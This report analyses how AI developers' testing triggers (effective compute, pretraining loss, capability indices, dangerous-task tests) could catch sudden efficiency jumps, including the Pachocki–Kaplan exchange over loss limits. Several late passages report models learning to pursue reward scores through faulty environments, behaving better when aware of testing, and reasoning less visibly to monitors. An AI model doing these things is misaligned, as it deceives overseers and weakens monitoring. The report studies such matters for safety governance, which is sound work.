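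A comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gives a very different result. Claude had almost the same time horizon as V3, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took eight times as much compute. An eightfold saving in six months equals more than 50× a year, far above most estimates of the trend. However, both time horizons could be anywhere from 9 to 34 minutes, and the estimate of Claude's compute is based on a rough remark by Amodei about its cost. The comparison makes it plausible that V3 was ahead of the trend, but it's too noisy to confirm it.

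Post-training gains can arrive quickly. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, only 25 days after V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was about 18% higher than V3's, while its time horizon was nearly 50% longer, at 27 minutes, though the intervals overlap here too. On the capability index, R1 scored above o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released four months earlier, but below the full o1. Epoch AI finds this catch-up less mysterious if efficiency improves several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

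DeepSeek kept much of the design it had used in V2 seven months earlier and improved it in many places to make V3. No single change was a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. A developer that asks whether each change is a major breakthrough can answer "no" every time and still end up with a model several times more efficient than the last one it tested.

### Reasoning models and the faster frontier

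OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to reason, releasing o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's review of the evidence puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on benchmarks of graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. However, these models used much more compute to answer each question.

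The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, and o1, released less than a month later, scored 142.3. The uncertainty intervals do not overlap. At the pace of progress before 2024, a gain of 12.5 points would have taken a year and a half. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so o1 may have used more than GPT-4o, but R1 suggests that training a model to reason can take little compute compared with pretraining.

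Small trials would probably have given little warning of the gains from reinforcement learning, which needs a model that already succeeds some of the time because otherwise there is nothing to reward. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites several studies in which small models gained much less from reinforcement learning than large ones. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale but finds no conclusive evidence. According to Epoch AI, reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4.

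Progress at the frontier sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024. The index result is based on the 17 models that set a new record during the four years covered. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two straight lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the statistical test, but it did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

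Reasoning models may not account for the whole acceleration, because the dates do not quite fit. The 90% interval for the turning point ends in August 2024, a month before o1-preview was released. But the method may have placed the turning point too early. It requires the two lines to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden step and may show one as a bend that begins before the step.

The index's record scores also hide larger jumps within a single company. The largest step between records since GPT-4 was o1's 5.9-point lead over the previous best model, equivalent to four and a half months of progress at the faster rate. OpenAI's jump from GPT-4o to o1 was twice as large, because other models had overtaken GPT-4o in the meantime. A developer's testing rule usually compares its new model with its own earlier models, so the rule must work for the larger jump.

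### How fast efficiency improves in an ordinary year

Efficiency also improves between the big jumps, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI used the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to calculate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The plausible range is 2× to 50×, and two other methods on similar data gave 10× and 20×. Ho and colleagues' older estimate, which covers only pretraining, is about 3× a year. Epoch AI also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher with a median of 16×, though Scher's own best guess is 20×.

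Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Some of the higher ones, including Scher's, measure catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Later developers have it easier because they know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of stronger models. In one early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. But imitating an existing model does not by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. A company at the frontier should therefore not plan for catch-up rates, though one some way behind probably should.

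All of these estimates are based on little data. In the Epoch AI article, Ho notes that his work assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is now about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

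Byrnes is much more sceptical and thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest to better data, longer inputs, engineering for particular hardware, and new kinds of training that an efficiency figure does not really describe. He suspects that Amodei's guess of about 4× a year overall counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore the efficiency that a company lost by moving to a larger cluster of chips.

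As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests dividing this reduction into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, though experiments support the emphasis on data.

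Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of seven model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the oldest dataset with the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times the compute. Together, the changes improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× that the two gains would give if they multiplied. The balance could be different in large models, which can learn from poorer data without much harm, and many improvements to model design matter mainly because they make very large runs possible. Still, a new dataset can make models much more capable at the same training compute, as a new architecture can.

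If efficiency improves by 10× a year, better methods alone will set off a fourfold effective-compute trigger every seven months. At 3× a year they will do so every 15 months, and at Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year it will take more than five years. Progress can be slow on average and still come in surprising jumps. Byrnes, for example, attributes most of the gain from better learning algorithms since 2017 to one architecture, the transformer.

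### New architectures in 2026

Most new designs published in 2026 bring modest gains. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) changes the proportions of the transformer's layers and tests the result with up to 8 billion parameters, which is unusually large for this kind of research. The new design needs 8.7% less compute for the same average accuracy, a multiplier of about 1.1. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.13 to 1.29 over a mixture-of-experts transformer, with no trend across four sizes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts larger concepts as well as single words. Its multiplier over OLMo-3, an open model, is 1.74 with both designs tuned at each compute budget.

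Some of the new designs do appear to gain a larger advantage at larger scale. *DAGFormer* (2026) adds connections between distant layers and lets the network predict which ones to use. The ordinary transformer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute to match it at the two smallest sizes, and 1.7 to 2.0 times as much at 300 million and 1 billion parameters. The fitted curves predict 2.3× at 10^21 FLOP, beyond the largest run, but their slopes differ by only about one standard error. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also finds compute multipliers that grow with scale for several changes to the transformer. The researchers tuned every architecture separately, since a badly tuned baseline can make another design's advantage seem to grow.

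The gain from mixture-of-experts models, which are already in wide use, may also have been underestimated. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant gain of about 2×. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with scale. These two estimates differ widely, but if either is right, developers have been getting much more from this design in large runs than their early trials would have suggested. Epoch AI, however, cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

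By far the largest gain reported in 2026 came from Magic, the coding start-up whose framework uses a benchmark score as its trigger. In September, Magic announced that its pretraining recipe was more than ten times as efficient as those of leading open models. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), one of its models matched the loss of the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on held-out text and code with about 50 times less compute. On mathematics, the advantage ranged from 15× over an Nvidia model to 127× over DeepSeek's. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and reported lower loss than any open base model.

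These figures compare one company's complete recipe with another's, so they reflect differences in data and commercial choices as well as in method. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Their training then looks wasteful next to a recipe designed only to minimise training compute. Magic also says that its gains accumulated over time, so the factor of 50 is not a jump between two successive Magic models. But if even a fifth of that factor comes from better methods, a rival that adopted the whole recipe at once would get a tenfold jump.

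### What size of jump to plan for

The table brings the four cases together.

| Change | Compute multiplier | From first result to large-scale use | Warning from small trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | About 8× in small trials, and 352× when extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP | Two to three years | Clear, but far too low |
| Chinchilla correction (2022) | About 4× for Gopher | Published together with a large model | Almost none |
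| Reasoning training (2024) | Roughly 10× on science and mathematics | Three months from o1-preview to o1 | Probably little |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | About 8× compared with a similar model six months older | Seven months from V2 to V3 | Partial, through V2 |

Excluding the extrapolated figure for the transformer, the multipliers range from about 4× to 10×. Byrnes quotes a similar account from Amodei, who says the leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes find ones worth about 2×, and "every once in a while" find ones worth about 10×. A tenfold jump between one model and the next is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a testing rule, but not an upper limit, since the transformer may well have exceeded it and a company could introduce two large improvements in the same model.

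The frequency of such jumps is much harder to estimate. There were three in the nine years from 2017 to 2025: the transformer, Chinchilla and reasoning training. If jumps arrive at random at a constant average rate, three in nine years is statistically compatible with anything from one a year to one every fifteen years. The sample is also biased, because these are the cases that became famous. Leading companies now publish little about their methods, so outsiders may never have heard of some of the tenfold gains that Amodei mentions. Human researchers made most of these discoveries, so the rate could change as AI systems take over more of the research.

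The time available to respond has varied just as much. The field had years to prepare for the transformer, but outsiders learned about Chinchilla only after DeepMind had finished training it, and R1 came out less than a month after V3. A tenfold jump would have exceeded both the fourfold trigger and the sixfold safety margin in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy if nobody had tested the model partway through training.

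## Choosing a measure that registers a gain at flat compute

A tenfold jump can trigger a testing rule only if the rule uses a measure that the jump changes. Raw training compute stays the same, which leaves effective compute, pretraining loss, and the trained model's capabilities. Capabilities can be measured with tests of general ability, which a capability index combines into one score, or with direct trials of dangerous tasks. These measures become available at different times, and each misses some kinds of gain.

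### Raw training compute

Raw compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can calculate before a run begins. If the developer counts reinforcement learning, the compute total also rises with heavier post-training, which pretraining loss does not reflect. But a developer that wants to stay under a compute trigger can leave reinforcement learning or synthetic data generation out of the count.

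In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN relays a later clarification that these compute figures include reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

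### Calculating effective compute

A developer that works from loss can calculate the compute multiplier in four steps:

1. Train several models of increasing size with the old method, measure their loss on the same held-out text, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
2. Measure the new model's loss on that text.
3. Find the compute at which the old method's curve reaches the same loss.
4. Divide that compute by the amount the new model actually used. The result is the compute multiplier.

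Suppose the curve for the old method is

L(C) = 1.5 + 0.3 × (C / 10^26)^−0.1

The 1.5 is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

| Compute with the old method | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.975 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.878 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.800 |
| 10^27 FLOP (extrapolated) | 1.738 |

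A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a loss of 1.738. The old method would have needed 10^27 FLOP to reach that loss, so the multiplier is 10^27 / 10^26 = 10.

The multiplier equals the growth in effective compute since the previous model only when training compute is flat. If the new model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the same loss, its multiplier would be 5, but its effective compute would still be ten times that of the earlier 10^26 model. A fourfold trigger concerns growth since the last full evaluation, so the developer should divide the new model's effective compute by that of the model it evaluated then.

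Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in the measured loss causes a large error in the multiplier. On this curve, a fourfold gain lowers the loss from 1.800 to 1.761, or about 2%. If the developer's measurement is off by up to 0.01, a true multiplier of 4 could be estimated as anything from 2.7 to 5.9. Extrapolating the curve adds further error. Another curve, with a floor of 1.6, can pass through the same losses at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP but would give a multiplier of about 13.5 instead of 10.

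A developer that prefers to report a smaller gain can lower the figure somewhat by retuning the old method with everything its engineers have learned since, which raises the baseline the new model has to beat, or by measuring loss on text where the new method helps least.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the same calculation but replaced loss with performance on relevant tasks. Suppose models trained with the old method solve 35% of a set of programming problems at 10^25 FLOP and 50% at 10^26, a gain of 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. A new model that solves 68% at 10^26 FLOP is 18 points ahead. If the trend is a straight line, that lead equals 1.2 tenfold increases, or a multiplier of about 16, compared with 10 from the loss curve. Task performance is more relevant to a safety framework than loss, but it is harder to extrapolate. The line cannot stay straight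 for long, because it would pass 100% after little more than three more tenfold increases, and the developer has no large models trained with the old method to show where it bends. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a test of the measure

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, under version 1.0 of its policy. It was the mid-sized model of its generation, but Anthropic said it outperformed the company's previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on a number of benchmarks, according to *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic also reported that the new model fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have required a full evaluation under the policy.

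The gain may in fact have been less than fourfold. A model can beat an older one on many benchmarks without four times its effective compute. The loss figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 allow a rough check. They were 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, with no floor, that difference corresponds to a threefold gain. An exponent of about −0.04 gives a fourfold gain, and −0.03 gives more than sixfold. The loss figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's conclusion but do not establish it, and Anthropic may have used different text for its 2024 estimate.

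A less favourable reading is that the measure was too narrow. Version 1.0 let Anthropic estimate effective compute from loss on a test set, and pretraining loss does not reflect fine-tuning. Later Sonnet models make this reading plausible. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. By loss alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same effective compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier. This does not prove that post-training explains the earlier gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when loss did fall.

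The benchmarks may also have made the new model look better than it is, since developers choose which results to announce. Outsiders could narrow down these possibilities if they had the estimate, the test set and the old method's curve. A statement that a model is below four gives them very little to check, since the estimate could be 1.1 or 3.9.

### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's proposal

Loss is easier to obtain without converting it into compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A loss of 0.904 means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%. A developer can measure loss in minutes at any checkpoint, long before the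 model can hold a conversation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the key to progress in general. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

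Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had already reached 0.732. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

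机器之心 summarises the case for using loss as the measure. Loss captures broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may itself be risky. Loss is attractive for a testing rule because it gives early warning. A new architecture that improves a model as much as ten times the compute would should noticeably lower the loss within the first weeks of a run.

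Some evidence suggests that loss works especially well for comparing architectures. In experiments with open models, even replacing the transformer with a quite different design had little effect on how loss on one body of text related to loss on another. Pretraining data and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, had a large effect. A developer that changes only the architecture can therefore interpret a lower loss much as it did before, but should be more careful if it has also changed the data.

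The OpenAI figures include a sudden change of the kind a trigger should catch. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4o (0.904) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

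OpenAI plotted loss against the date, so the chart does not show whether the faster fall in loss came at flat compute. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without the compute used for each model, outsiders cannot calculate its effective compute or separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it misses what reinforcement learning adds, developers can game it easily, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

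Kaplan's main evidence that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's models. The table lists OpenAI's published losses next to scores on Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a second Chinese report on the post, gives the same index scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
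| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Epoch AI's public index shows a similar gap of about 12.5 points. Nearly all of the improvement must have come after pretraining, so an effective-compute estimate based on loss would have shown no gain. GPT-4.5, a larger model, shows the opposite problem, because a limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped it but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

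Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. To measure how much a loss limit would miss, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's index from the pretrained model's loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved. If the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a trigger based on loss would have missed about half of the progress.

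Loss can also change without a matching change in the index. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found that the index had not sped up nearly as much in 2026 as the improvement in OpenAI's loss. Newer models may have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test without improving them as much at everything else. Ivanov's results weigh against that explanation, at least for open models, because the 52% figure hardly changed when the test text was web pages or other material instead of code. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that its held-out set is small.

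### Comparing and gaming loss

Loss figures from different companies are not comparable because, as The Rupture Brief points out, each company tests on its own code. Anthropic's losses are far below all of OpenAI's, ranging from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. But the companies also use different tokenizers, and Anthropic's splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

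Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 900 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment is not hard to make.

A developer that compares its new model only with its own earlier ones can avoid most of this by keeping the test set fixed and counting per character, but it has to do so deliberately. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer the company adopted with GPT-4o.

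Gaming is a more serious problem. Kaplan argues, as 机器之心 reports it, that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because neither customers nor staff use a model for its loss. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss and can still be arbitrarily capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also expects that developers could easily raise the loss with trivial damage to the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a developer could game loss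 by deliberately sabotaging its results on a given dataset.

A developer can distort the measure without intending to. One of Kaplan's examples is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting one token after another. Such a model trains on a different objective, so its loss may not be on the same scale as a transformer's. The next architecture that improves capability at flat compute could therefore have a loss that can't be compared with the old loss curve, and a rule that depends on loss needs a fallback for that case.

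### Would a loss limit favour reinforcement learning?

Kaplan expects that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would pretrain smaller models, put them through much more reinforcement learning, and even move next-token prediction into that stage. Kaplan thinks this path may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practices tasks for rewards. A badly designed reward in one of them can teach the model to pursue the score instead of the task, and intensive training amplifies the error. Anthropic has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

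Kaplan also published the results of automated alignment audits of four models that went through post-training together. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model got stronger: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score.

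Falling loss also carries a risk, because models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has found such a trend and reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts the point but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

This part of the dispute matters less for a testing rule than for a limit. A limit forbids training past a certain point, so a developer has a strong reason to find a way around it. A testing rule requires some weeks of testing, and a false alarm does little harm. A measure that misses reinforcement learning is just as damaging in both cases, because a testing rule that is never triggered leads to no tests.

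The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements" besides loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but also wants developers to track a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How a capability index is built

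Models quickly approach the maximum score on a single benchmark. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A tenfold jump between two models that both score near the top of such a test would hardly show in their results.

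A capability index avoids this by combining many tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one based on nearly 40 benchmarks. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapts item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

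score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50% on it. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Because models and benchmarks are on the same scale, not every model has to be run on every benchmark.

An easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 110 and a hard one a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model at 145 should score 97% and 38%. The hard benchmark clearly separates the two models, while the easy one has almost stopped registering progress. The index uses both.

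The index's units have no meaning of their own. Epoch AI advises users to look only at differences, and when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The equation C = k log₁₀(F) + b can be used to convert a compute trigger into points, because a fourfold increase in compute adds 0.6k. The best score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, while effective compute has grown about 30-fold a year if training compute grows 5x and efficiency 6x. Those rates imply a k of about 10, which makes a fourfold trigger equal to about 6 points. If efficiency grows between 2x and 50x a year, the trigger could be anywhere from 4 to 9 points.

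Even at 9 points, the steps from GPT-4o to o1 and from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have set off the trigger. Smaller gains are harder to tell from noise. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, a score of 136.6 with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval is five points wide, nearly as large as the trigger.

An index reflects gains from every stage of training, but only after they have happened. An untuned checkpoint from the middle of pretraining will score too low because it can't follow instructions well enough to take the tests. The score also depends on how much help the model gets. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A developer that wanted a low score could give its own model poor tools or little time to reason.

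Kaplan argues that this kind of cheating is less tempting than cheating on loss, since a developer must either make its product worse and lose customers, or misreport the results, which an auditor is more likely to discover. That is true of published scores, but less so of a private test of an unreleased model, which no customer sees.

Companies can also build their own versions. Anthropic's covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*. It overlaps little with public tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Private benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data, but nobody outside the company can recalculate the score.

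### Direct tests of dangerous tasks

An index averages over many subjects, so it can hide a large gain in one of them. A model that becomes much better at virology and no better at anything else might gain a point or less on the index, and only a virology test will reliably detect the change.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the most realistic kind of test, which simulates a substantial part of an attack from beginning to end. For biological weapons, evaluators might ask novices to simulate the main steps in sequence, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Such a trial measures nearly the same ability that a capability threshold describes, whatever method produced the gain. Because it is slow and expensive, it suits a full evaluation better than a check every few weeks on whether one is due. For that check,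 a developer can use a short automated set of questions or tasks in each dangerous area, though these are less like the real threat.

Direct tests measure only the abilities their designers thought to include. A developer can also get a reassuring result by making a weak effort to draw out the model's abilities, which is hard for an outsider to notice from the final score alone.

### Which measures cover which jump

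The table shows what each measure would register if the other sources of improvement stayed the same. An effective-compute estimate based on loss belongs in the loss column, and one based on performance belongs in the index or task column.

| Source of the jump | Raw compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Direct task tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture or training recipe | No | Yes, during pretraining | Yes, after post-training | Yes, in the areas tested |
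| Better pretraining data | No | Yes, if the test text is similar | Yes, after post-training | Yes, in the areas tested |
| More reinforcement learning | Only if the count includes it | No | Yes | Yes, in the areas tested |
| A better reinforcement learning method | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the areas tested |
| Longer reasoning at the time of use | No | No | Yes, if the tests allow it | Yes, if the tests allow it |
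| A gain confined to one dangerous field | No | Barely | Barely | Yes, if a test covers the field |

For a new architecture, loss at early checkpoints gives the first warning, and an index score after post-training shows whether the gain carried over into useful ability. Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning don't show up in loss, so the developer must rely on the index and rerun it after each substantial change to a finished model. Short tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research cover narrow gains that both loss and the index miss. A large enough change in any one of these measures should trigger a full evaluation. If the rule required a change in all of them, o1 would not have needed a full evaluation, because its loss was the same as GPT-4o's.

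## Testing a new architecture at small scale before the large run

A developer can estimate a jump in capability before it pays for a large training run. It trains the old and new designs at several small sizes, fits a curve of loss against compute for each, and extends both curves to the compute planned for the large run. The distance between the curves there gives a predicted compute multiplier. The trials are cheap, but the prediction can be badly wrong if the new design's advantage changes with scale.

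### Running the trials

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure of this kind for a public platform where researchers file and review new architectures. The old and new designs share the same training data, tokenizer and test text, so any difference in loss comes from the architecture. Researchers train both designs at five budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. In the version that uses the least compute, they train one model per budget and reuse the settings that suited the old design. In the most thorough version, they train several model sizes at each budget and tune the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed between weight updates) for each one. They compare only finished runs, because the ranking of two designs can reverse when the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

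With five model sizes and 16 combinations of settings, the thorough version takes 400 runs and about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP per design, roughly 0.01% of a 10^26 FLOP run. A developer of large models can also add one trial at 10^24 FLOP, which would use 1% of the large run's compute and reduce the extrapolation from six orders of magnitude to two.

Tuning matters most at the smallest sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They also trained transformers of 4 million to 34 million parameters with random settings and tried to recover the scaling curve. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they found no usable curve. With 64, the curve was visible but imprecise. It predicted the loss of larger models accurately only with 256.

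Small-scale trials can hide a jump in capability if the new architecture is poorly tuned. Engineers have spent years tuning the transformer, but a new architecture usually starts with settings borrowed from older designs. Unless someone tunes it properly, it will perform worse in the trials than it could, and the developer will underestimate the gain.

### When the gain grows with scale

Suppose that with compute C, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) is a·C^−α under the old design and b·C^−β under the new one, and that both designs have the same floor. The exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as compute grows. To find the multiplier, the developer works out how much compute C* the old design would need to match the new design at C:

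a·C*^−α = b·C^−β

Solving for C* gives (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α), and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

m(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* is consistent with this case, since the exponents of its two designs matched to three digits. If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so by this formula the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A multiplier can also shrink. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but did harm once there was enough compute.

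If α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the exponent β/α − 1 is 0.2. Compute grows by a factor of a million between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, so a multiplier of 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP grows by a factor of 1,000,000^0.2, or about 16, to about 24. The table uses a = 10 and b = 15.53, which produce these values.

| Compute | Reducible loss, old design | Reducible loss, new design | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.259 | 1.292 | 0.6 |
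| 10^20 FLOP | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.794 | 0.743 | 3.8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.631 | 0.564 | 9.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.501 | 0.428 | 24 |

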